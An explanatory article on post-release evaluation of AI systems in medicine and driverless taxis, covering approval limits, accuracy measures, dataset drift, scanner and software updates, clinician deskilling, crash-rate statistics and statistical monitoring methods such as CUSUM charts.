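# Continual evaluation of AI systems after release in medicine and autonomous driving

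## What is being checked when an AI system is evaluated after release?

Post-deployment evaluation means repeatedly measuring how an AI system performs in real use after its release, against a stated standard. Hospitals evaluate software that reads scans or estimates a patient's risk of disease, while car companies and road regulators evaluate self-driving vehicles. Both kinds of system pass tests before release, but those tests cover past cases under particular conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wrote in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that retrospective tests help set a baseline but "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

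Two systems, one from each field, show what the checking involves.

### What an approval covers

Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, software from a British company, examines CT scans of the head and alerts clinicians when it finds signs of a bleed inside the skull or a blocked large artery. A doctor still reads every scan, and the alerts only affect which scans come first. The FDA (2025) cleared the tool in August 2025, meaning it judged the tool substantially equivalent to an earlier version already on the US market. US law separates clearance from full approval, but "approval" here covers both. For bleeds, the main evidence was a set of 341 past scans for which three neuroradiologists agreed on the correct answers. The tool had to score above 80% on two measures of accuracy, and it scored above 96% on both.

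Those results hold under certain conditions. The patients are adults whose symptoms began within the past 24 hours, and the scanner comes from Siemens, GE or Philips. The patients have had no brain surgery in the past six weeks and no stroke diagnosis in the past four, and their scans show no tumour, metal coil or movement blur. Clinicians must not take the absence of an alert as an all-clear. The approval therefore supports only the claim that this version met this standard when used in this way, on these patients and this equipment. If a hospital buys a scanner of another make, the company updates the software, or busy doctors become less careful when no alert comes, the tool may work as well as before. But the 341 scans no longer show that it does, so someone has to check again.

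*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that shows users a versioned label for each imaging AI model. The label lists the model's intended use, eligible patients, known ways of failing and date of last revalidation. The platform does not make a model available to clinicians without one.

The second example is the driverless taxi service of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body SAE International uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for features that perform the complete driving task. An ADS does so only within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design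 Domain* (2026) describes the domain that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. It includes every type of road, every speed limit, day and night, rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. It applies to two vehicle models and a mapped area, and Waymo says it completes a validation process before it goes driverless anywhere new.

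A taxi company has a strong incentive to expand where it operates, and Waymo is doing so quickly. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put its reach at 14 cities in September. California requires additional evidence for changes to what a permit allows. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the maker of an ordinary passenger vehicle must log at least 50,000 test miles for a first permit. To change the permit's operating parameters, it must log at least 25,000 more and update its safety argument.

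*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) calls a single external test of a medical prediction model "only a snapshot" and argues for dropping the phrase "externally valid", because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time.

### Measures for a tool that reads scans

To score the tool, an evaluator needs a label for each case, meaning the correct answer. In the Brainomix study the neuroradiologists supplied the labels. The percentages that the company reported work out to these counts:

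| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 161 (true positives) | 6 (false negatives) | 167 |
| No bleed | 6 (false positives) | 168 (true negatives) | 174 |

Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that trigger an alert, here 161 of 167 (96.4%). Specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that trigger no alert, here 168 of 174 (96.6%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It is also 161 of 167, but only because the tool happened to miss six bleeds and raise six false alerts.

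Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is the figure a radiologist notices during a shift, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. Almost half of the test scans showed a bleed. At a hospital where only 5% do, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would raise about 48 correct alerts and 33 false ones per 1,000 scans, so only about 60% of its alerts would be right. The drop is steeper for rarer conditions. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* gives the example of screening for type 1 diabetes, which affects about 0.55% of people. With 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, roughly one positive result in ten would be correct. How common a condition is often varies between hospitals. In a study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at cancer centres had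 a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere.

Sensitivity and specificity also vary, even within the conditions of the approval. Only seven of the scans with a bleed came from Siemens machines. The tool caught six, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from 49% to 99%. Siemens scanners are on the approved list, but this result gives almost no information about how well the tool detects bleeds on them. In a second, smaller Brainomix study with other patients, the tool raised false bleed alerts on about 12% of scans without a bleed, compared with 3% in the first study. About half of the bleed-free scans in the second study came from patients with a blocked artery, which may explain the higher rate. The company described its results for bleeds in the two studies as consistent, which was true for sensitivity, but a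 hospital whose patients resemble the second group would get more than three times as many false alarms per bleed-free scan.

Many medical AI tools compute a score or probability and compare it with an operating threshold, the level above which they raise an alert or call a case positive. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that choosing the threshold is a medical judgement. For its example, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. If a hospital changes the threshold, sensitivity and specificity both change, so the figures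 from the tool's approval no longer apply.

The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Scaida BrainCT-ICH (v1.0), another bleed detector that the FDA (2025) cleared in November, had an AUC of 0.926 on 294 past scans, with 86.7% sensitivity and 88.7% specificity. Comparing these results with Brainomix's does not show which product is better, because the two companies used different patients and a different mix of scanners.

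AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. Calibration measures how well those probabilities agree with the frequencies that follow. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should turn out to have the disease. Dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but a woman who almost certainly had cancer would fall below any sensible threshold for surgery. Users cannot see this kind of error when a model only issues an alert, but when it reports a risk, the error can decide the treatment. Calibration is usually the first property to deteriorate when a model moves to a new place or ages.

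An evaluator can track some useful measures without labels, such as the share of scans that trigger alerts, the mix of scanners and patients, and the delay before an alert arrives. In the Brainomix tests, that delay was between 58 and 151 seconds, against a limit of three and a half minutes. These measures can show that something has changed, but they don't show that the alerts are right.

### Measures for a driverless taxi

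The basic measure for a driving system is its crash rate per million miles, which is the number of crashes of a given severity divided by the number of miles driven, in millions. Raw counts are misleading because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if each car drives more safely than before. The relevant distance is rider-only miles. In an early comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues define these as miles driven without a human driver in the vehicle or at a remote control.

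Waymo counted 271.3 million such miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77, which is an estimate of how often human drivers would have such crashes on comparable roads. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for the benchmark. Waymo publishes the comparison itself, but it bases its own crash rates on reports that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires from every operator.

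Like any sensitivity figure, these rates depend on the conditions in which they were measured. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so moving the fleet from one city to the other would change what counts as a good result. The rates also depend on how severe a collision must be to count. Among Waymo's reported collisions that did not involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, about 41% changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour, so a count of all collisions would include many minor ones.

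Evaluators therefore also look at events that precede harm or occur without it. California asks permit applicants for records of braking events and immobilised vehicles as well as collisions. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) distinguishes leading indicators, which give early warning, from lagging ones such as accumulated incident rates. Leading indicators produce data much sooner, but somebody has to show that an improvement in them, such as fewer hard stops, goes with fewer injuries.

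### Monitoring, re-audit, incident reports and the safety case

The term "monitoring" is clearer when kept for frequent, mostly automatic measurement with limits that trigger action, though people use it loosely for everything that happens after release. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which draws on BMW's automated driving system, gives the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet, in which a car stops driving normally and brings itself to a safer state. In health care, several parties share the work. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track the stability of the software and hospitals to watch how it affects clinical work. However, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only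 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

A re-audit is a periodic, deliberate re-examination of a system, preferably by someone independent of its maker. The auditor collects fresh labels, repeats the original measurements and asks whether they were the right ones, which an automatic dashboard cannot do. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) calls for re-evaluation at intervals fixed in advance. For systems that keep learning and that nobody can monitor properly, it suggests licences that expire, so that the maker has to validate the system again.

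Incident reporting checks individual events. Medical device makers must report certain adverse events to the FDA, and operators of driverless cars must report crashes. A single report can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in averages. But failure rates can't be calculated from reports alone, because reports leave out the cases where nothing went wrong. Reporting also depends on someone noticing the failure. If an AI system doesn't flag a patient's bleed and the doctor reads the scan an hour late, staff may assume the delay was due to a busy night.

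The measurements serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. California requires a safety case that covers hardware and software faults, the safety of the intended function, the AI itself, cybersecurity and daily operation. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, uses safety performance indicators to check the argument against live data. Each indicator has a threshold and is tied to one claim in the argument. Suppose the claim is that the cars detect pedestrians at night early enough to stop, and the indicator is the rate of late detections. If that rate rises above its threshold, the claim is false, and the company has to fix the cars or revise the argument.

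### Late answers and rare crashes

Medicine and driving need the same kinds of checking but run into different obstacles. In medicine, it is hard to get reliable labels to compare with the system's output. The bleed detector is a fairly easy case because a doctor reads every scan anyway, but the label usually comes from one doctor, whereas the approval study used three, and experts disagree more than outsiders might expect. Van Calster and colleagues describe an experiment in which seven radiologists looked for pneumonia in the same 100 chest X-rays, and all seven agreed on only 52. A model that predicts disease years ahead has no label until those years have passed. Treatment can also make the label permanently unavailable. If a warning leads doctors to prevent the event, the record shows a patient who stayed well, so the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

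Establishing that an airbag opened doesn't require a panel of experts. Waymo's cars record their own collisions, and the law requires the company to report them. But there are few severe crashes to count. Waymo estimates that it has had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark implies, a 95% reduction, which leaves about three in 271 million miles. One more would raise the rate by a third. A new software version could be noticeably worse in some unusual situation and still go many months without a serious crash. When a crash does happen, its cause may take longer to determine than its severity. Waymo's counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

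## Why does a system that passed its tests need testing again?

An approval study measures how a model performs with particular patients, machines and staff. If any of these changes, the model's error rate can change too, even if the model itself does not.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts the changes by which probabilities shift and which stay the same. Here X is the input, such as a scan or a set of blood tests, and Y is the correct answer. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but the chance of each answer given the input, P(Y | X), does not. In label shift, the disease becomes rarer or more common, so P(Y) changes, but patients with the disease look the same as before, so P(X | Y) does not. In concept drift, P(Y | X) itself changes, so the same blood test result points to a different answer than before. Real hospitals seldom face only one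 of these changes at a time.

### When the patients change

Guan and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with a model trained on elderly patients and now used for younger ones. The right answer for each kind of patient is the same as before, but the model can still do worse overall, because a model learns well only where it has plenty of examples. Its predictions for 30-year-olds may have been poor all along, and now it makes more of them.

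Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Western Australia, from 2016 and 2017. The model predicts whether a patient will need a bed from what the triage nurse writes down. They then ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. In all but one quarter, the mix of complaints that brought people in differed from the training years by more than the usual cut-off for a large shift.

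The model still ranked patients well, with an average AUC of 0.875 compared with 0.860 in training. But its bed forecast, which adds up the patients' probabilities, went from almost exact to off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. The hospital saw about 208 emergency patients a day, so if every probability is too high, or every one too low, by three or four percentage points, the ranking hardly changes but the forecast misses by about seven beds. Covariate shift was probably not the only cause. The worst quarter coincided with the state's first major COVID-19 wave, which may have changed who got a bed as well as who came to the hospital.

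The pandemic caused more abrupt problems elsewhere. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, mention a hospital that shut down its model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after the model began raising more than twice as many alerts as before.

Label shift, here a change in how common a disease is among patients, can lower a tool's positive predictive value even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the share of patients with the disease falls from 10% to 2%, the share of its positive results that are correct falls from 50% to about 16%.

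| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 18 |
| Patients without it | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | 15.5% |

The software works as well as before, but doctors may well conclude that it has broken, because they used to find disease behind every second alert and now find it behind roughly one in six. In both columns, an alert multiplies the odds of disease by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). Odds of 1 to 9 become 9 to 9, or 50%, while odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49, or 15.5%.

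A change in prevalence also makes predicted probabilities inaccurate. If a model trained at 10% prevalence gives a patient a 50% risk, the correct figure at 2% prevalence is about 16%, even if the model ranks patients perfectly. Conversely, a sepsis model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition will tend to underestimate risk at one where 20% do.

Something like this happened to models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* followed seven types of model on national records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and all seven continued to rank patients well. But Guan and colleagues, summarising nine years of kidney-injury results, report that calibration deteriorated. They attribute this to simultaneous changes in event rates (label shift) and in the links between the predictors and the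 outcome (concept drift).

Intensive care offers a clearer example of concept drift. Doctors there have long used scores that estimate a patient's risk of dying, and *Changes in hospital mortality for United States intensive care unit admissions* describes "model fade", in which the scores predict too many deaths among more recent patients. Hospital care appears to have improved in the meantime. Among US patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, risk-adjusted mortality fell by 18% to 46% from 1994 to 2007. Risk adjustment accounts for how ill patients were, so healthier arrivals should not explain the fall, although recording more diagnoses can make the same patients look sicker on paper. If the improvement was real, the same blood pressure and laboratory values had come to mean a better chance of survival. A new guideline can change what test results mean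 immediately, by assigning a different diagnosis to the same results.

### New machines and new versions

Grampian, a region in north-east Scotland, screened women for breast cancer on five mammography machines of the same make and model. Researchers later ran a commercial AI called Mia on 55,916 of these screens, taken between 2016 and 2019. With a threshold chosen for the region, Mia would have recalled (called back for further tests) between 8% and 13% of women each month while the machines ran version 1.7 of their own software. Four of the machines then moved to version 1.8, and Mia would have recalled between 24% and 39% of the women screened on that version each month.

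Mia itself had not been altered, and the first human reader's monthly recall rate stayed between 2.5% and 7.9% throughout. The case is convincing because the four machines were upgraded on different dates, and the jump came on each machine at the date of its own upgrade. A change in the women or the season would have shown up on all the machines together. Presumably the upgrade changed how the machines processed images in a way that affected Mia's readings but not the radiologists'. The vendor supplied separate thresholds for the two versions, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. With these, Mia caught 91% of the cancers that screening had found and recalled 13% of women, still more than twice the first reader's rate.

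More than one product has this problem. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016. It recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older machine from the same manufacturer. In 2023 they ran the system in shadow mode, meaning on live cases with no influence on care, at 12 London sites, using a threshold set from 2016 data. In the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC was 0.98 in both periods. After the team raised the threshold, the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

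An update also changes the AI that the approval study measured, even when the new version is better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara, another commercial breast screening tool, on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway. Transpara grades each examination from 1 to 10. The old version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the new one to 93.5%. Of the 200 cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, after radiologists had seen nothing wrong, the old version gave a 10 to 90 and the new one to 89. A clinic that bought the update to catch more of these cancers would have gained nothing, and a clinic that gives every grade-10 case an extra reading would need to recalculate its workload. Updates can also make a model worse at something it used to do well, which engineers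 call catastrophic forgetting. Guan and colleagues warn that this can affect rare diseases and small groups of patients.

The vendor of a general-purpose language model may also change it without the hospital doing anything. Guan and colleagues report that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, changed 25.5% of its answers when researchers gave it the same radiology exam questions several months apart. That figure probably overstates the effect of updates, because such models can give different answers to the same question on the same day.

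### Wider use, and users who adapt

Mia's makers had trained it on images from several manufacturers' machines, including those of Grampian's supplier, but nobody had evaluated it on the model of machine Grampian used. At the threshold it was supplied with, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service actually recalled 5.0%. A list of approved manufacturers can therefore be too coarse to show which machines a tool has been tested on.

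Hospitals also differ in less visible ways. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) describes a pneumonia detector that did well in internal tests but whose performance varied widely between hospitals, because it had learned to recognise features of the site unrelated to pneumonia. Tests using only images from the model's home hospital would miss this problem. Kopanitsa also cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals adopted and which did poorly in external evaluations of routine use.

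The people who use a system may also change. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors did without the tool once they were used to it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while staff were getting used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

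The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association between the AI's introduction and lower detection remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, points out that the season, the mix of patients or an existing trend could also explain the drop.

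A Norwegian trial, by contrast, suggests that doctors do not lose skill after using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after, a difference well within chance. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for patients and other factors, that final rate showed no gain over the first. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate colonoscopy study, also calls the evidence reassuring.

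The two trials may conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so whatever the doctors missed was probably small, and a count that starts at five millimetres could exclude it. The Polish result is still unconfirmed, but it matters a good deal if it is right, because the unaided doctor is both the backup when the AI fails and the standard for judging it. In a trial that switches the tool on and off by the day, the whole difference between the two kinds of day would count as the AI's benefit, including any part that came from doctors getting worse without it.

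### Driverless cars in untested combinations

A driverless taxi faces many of the same kinds of change. A new city has a different mix of streets, junctions and cyclists, which is covariate shift. Moving there can also cause concept drift, because traffic rules differ between cities. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light unless a sign forbids it, but in New York City only where a sign allows it. The correct action for the same camera image of a red light and an empty crossing can therefore differ between cities.

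Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car on a freeway at 65 miles per hour needs about 4.7 times the distance it needs at 30, and its sensors must detect a stopped vehicle from much further away. Stopping is also a riskier fallback there. If the system can't determine what to do on a side street, it can stop the car at the kerb with little risk, but a car stopped in a freeway lane is a hazard. Rain lengthens braking distances further, makes it harder for sensors to detect objects and changes how other people drive. Road layouts can also change daily, as in construction zones, where robotaxis have had problems.

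A system may have been tested in each driving condition separately but not in every combination. Fourteen cities, streets and freeways, dry and wet roads, and day and night make 112 combinations. If Waymo had spread its 271 million driverless miles evenly over them, each would have about 2.4 million miles and, at the company's overall rate, one or two crashes with an injury. The actual miles are spread far less evenly, since a newly opened city has hardly any. They also come from successive software releases. When a release changes how the car judges gaps in traffic, strictly speaking the mileage count for every combination restarts at zero.

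Miles driven on earlier software or in another city keep some of their value, because most of the code usually survives a release and a pedestrian in Atlanta looks much like one in Phoenix. How much they keep is a matter of judgement. California, for example, asks for 25,000 further test miles, half the original number, before a change to a permit. Those miles can show whether the car copes with its new surroundings. At Waymo's crash rate, though, the chance of an injury crash in 25,000 miles is only about one in sixty, so they can't show that the crash rate hasn't risen.

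### How often performance declines, and how fast

Researchers have measured how long medical models remain useful. Young and Steele, whose 2022 study Guan and colleagues summarise, used 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, covering 2016 to 2018. They built models that predict, when a patient arrives as an emergency, whether that patient will die in hospital, and tracked the four best for two and a half years. The models remained useful for more than a year after training, but gradually declined and then needed retraining. Ten-fold cross-validation, a standard test, was a poor guide to how long they would last. This method splits the data into ten parts, then repeatedly trains on nine and tests on the tenth. Each part usually mixes old and new records, so the test doesn't show how a model trained on old records performs on newer ones.

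Kopanitsa found a faster decline in four systems that were in daily use at one large healthcare organisation. The study covers 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds, and between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions per system. The table gives AUC and calibration slope. The slope should be 1, and a lower value generally means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low.

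| System | AUC: validation | AUC: after six months | Slope: validation | Slope: after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from CT and MR scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually worsened before ranking did. In the first six months, the ward system's AUC, which measures ranking, fell by only 0.01, while its calibration slope fell to 0.88. The exception was the scan-based system, whose ranking worsened more than that of the other three.

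The likely cause is missing or late data rather than a new disease or a new population. Changes in the patients' demographics had almost no association with the loss of calibration. Missing inputs had a much stronger one, and so, in three of the four systems, did late inputs, such as a laboratory value still pending when the model ran or a nursing note not yet filled in. This may partly explain why the Maryland models lasted longer, since researchers who work from discharge records get them after the stay is over, when these gaps have mostly been filled. Kopanitsa's evidence comes from four systems in one organisation, so it cannot give a general rate of decline. Some of the apparent error may also come from staff acting on the warnings and preventing the predicted event.

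Guan and colleagues report strong evidence that the performance of five models for predicting heart surgery risk declined on UK data from 2012 to 2019. Another analysis found decline in 91% of 128 pairings of models and datasets, but *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that the pairings came from many fields and that the figure does not estimate how many medical tools will degrade. No study cited here supports a standard period after which an approval should expire.

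### Are many models stable anyway?

Some models continue to perform well on new data. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained six models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury, one per condition at each of two German hospitals, and tested them on later years up to 2021. The two datasets held about 371,000 cases in total. AUC did not differ significantly between years for any condition at either hospital, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports only a modest drop in AUC when a model that predicts death after surgery moved to live data.

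The German study also takes up the question of harm. Calibration did shift for sepsis and delirium, so the team calculated net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones at an exchange rate set by the threshold:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of patients and p is the threshold probability. At a threshold of 10%, one false alert cancels one ninth of the benefit of a correct alert. Net benefit did not differ significantly between years at the thresholds of interest. That makes sense, because a wrong probability affects an alert only if it moves the patient across the threshold. At 10%, a patient whose risk is 30% gets the alert whether the model estimates it at 30% or 40%, but a patient whose risk is 8% gets an unwarranted alert if the model estimates it at 12%.

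This is a fair argument, and harm is the right thing to measure. Guan and colleagues write that treating every shift as dangerous can lead to false alarms, wasted effort and even the switching off of systems that were working. But the German result is weaker than it looks. Sepsis affected only about 2% of patients at either hospital, so a real loss in performance could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. The models ran on stored records, where late and missing inputs cause less trouble than in live use. Several of the researchers also work for Dedalus HealthCare, which sells hospital software.

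A stable AUC is reassuring only for some uses. The Perth model would have been fine for deciding which patients to look at first, but it was off by seven beds as a planning tool. Retraining it every three or six months cut the average error to between four and four and a half beds, although the error still grew over the years while AUC rose. The two mammography systems had excellent AUCs but would have sent far too many women for further tests. Whether a shift does harm therefore depends on how the hospital uses the output, which a general claim that models are stable leaves out.

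A good record also does little to rule out a sudden change. In Grampian, Mia's recall rate had stayed within a few percentage points from month to month, with no sign of the change that would come with version 1.8.

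## How is a decline detected when the correct answers are known?

A hospital that has labels can count its AI's mistakes, but the count varies from month to month even when nothing has changed. Suppose a tool misses 10% of bleeds and the hospital sees 30 bleeds a month. The tool will miss three a month on average, but by chance it will miss six or more in about 7% of months. If its miss rate doubles to 20%, it will miss six a month on average, but it will still miss five or fewer in about 43% of months.

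Whoever sets the alarm therefore has to trade false alarms against missed declines. An alarm set at six misses a month has a 60% chance of going off falsely at least once a year, and it still fails to go off in 43% of months when the miss rate has doubled. An alarm set at eight goes off falsely less than once in a hundred months, but it goes off in only about one in four months when the rate has doubled.

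*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) borrows two terms from hospital quality control. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter of a system that works as specified. Special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change, such as a new treatment guideline. An alarm is useful to the extent that it detects special-cause variation without being set off by common-cause variation.

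### How large a drop matters

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin and colleagues (2025) propose a formal test. Let M₀ be the tool's performance before release, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop that the hospital will tolerate. The two hypotheses are:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The null hypothesis, H₀, is the assumption that stands until the data contradict it strongly enough. Here H₀ is that any decline is no larger than τ, so the hospital raises an alarm only when the data show a larger one.

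A more obvious test, with "nothing has changed" as its null hypothesis, would reject that hypothesis almost every time given enough data, because something has always changed a little. If a hospital has 100,000 labelled cases from each period, for example, accuracy might fall from 90.0% to 89.6%. A drop that small would not interest a doctor, but it is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand.

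*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) makes the same argument about changes in the patients. In one example, the share of cases in one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the two classes remain just as easy to tell apart, so the model keeps working. An alarm there would waste money and time. The paper also allows the margin to be a ratio, which suits low error rates. For a tool with a 2% error rate, a tolerated rise of five percentage points would let errors more than triple.

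When samples are small, the test can miss a drop larger than the margin. Brainomix's bleed detector caught 161 of 167 bleeds (96.4%) in its approval study. Suppose a hospital tolerates a drop of five percentage points and has labels for 100 new bleeds. At the usual 5% error level, the tool's measured sensitivity would have to fall to about 85% before the test showed a drop larger than the margin. A fall to 87% would pass because the test has to allow for chance in both samples.

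The test proposed by Dolin and colleagues can't demonstrate sustained performance with the hypotheses as they write them, although they describe it as particularly useful for that purpose. A hospital with ten labels will almost never reject H₀, so failing to reject it is not evidence that the tool still performs well. To show that performance has held, the hospital would have to reverse the hypotheses, so that H₀ is an excessive decline, and then reject H₀.

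They also propose a test against a fixed minimum. It ignores earlier performance, so a hospital probably needs both tests. The FDA study of the bleed detector required it to detect more than 80% of bleeds. A tool that had fallen from 96% to 85% would still pass, while missing about four times as many bleeds as before.

Guan and colleagues give a simpler rule, which is to raise an alarm whenever measured performance falls more than a set amount below its validation level. The rule makes no allowance for chance, so it can raise an alarm when the tool hasn't become worse. With 30 bleeds a month and an allowed drop of five percentage points, a tool whose true miss rate is still 10% would trigger an alarm in about 18% of months.

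### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. If a hospital runs it every week on that week's cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Staff who investigate two or three false alarms a year and find nothing wrong will probably stop investigating.

Testing all the accumulated data each week, instead of only the latest, slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 streams of data in which nothing changed, and checked each one repeatedly as it grew to 1,000 observations. They used a standard confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked once, but as they kept checking, the share of streams with a false alarm soon passed 10%.

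The textbook remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted probability of a false alarm among the tests. With 52 weekly tests, each is allowed about 0.1% instead of 5%. This controls false alarms, but each test then needs much stronger evidence, and if the monitoring has no end date, the hospital has to divide the probability among infinitely many tests. In the simulations, one way of dividing it gave bounds that did not tighten as the data grew.

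Factories faced this problem long before hospitals did, and they used control charts to address it. In the simplest kind, named after Walter Shewhart, staff plot one number per week or month and draw limits, commonly three standard deviations above and below the average. If the numbers follow a bell curve, about one point in 370 falls outside the limits by chance, so a weekly chart gives a false alarm about once every seven years.

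But a Shewhart chart tests each point separately. In the hospital with 30 bleeds a month, the upper limit is eight misses. Six misses a month for four months would not cross it, although 24 misses in 120 bleeds is strong evidence that the tool's miss rate has risen above 10%.

### Adding up the evidence: CUSUM

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, carries the evidence forward from case to case. It keeps a running score:

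S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + w_t)

Here S_t is the score after case t, and w_t is the weight of that case. To calculate the weight, the hospital divides the probability of the observed result if performance had declined by its probability if performance had not, then takes the logarithm of that ratio. The hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches a limit, h.

For a miss rate that might have risen from 10% to 20%, there are two possible weights for each positive case:

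- a miss adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693
- a catch subtracts 0.118, because ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118

While the tool works well, the score stays close to zero. A single miss raises it from zero to 0.693, and six catches in a row bring it back. Five misses in a row would take it from zero past a limit of 3. A score of 3 means that the cases since the score was last zero are about 20 times more probable at a 20% miss rate than at 10%, since e³ is about 20. The score is not allowed to fall below zero because nobody knows in advance when a decline will begin. Otherwise, a year of good performance would build up a large negative score, which the misses from a new fault would have to cancel before the score could reach the limit.

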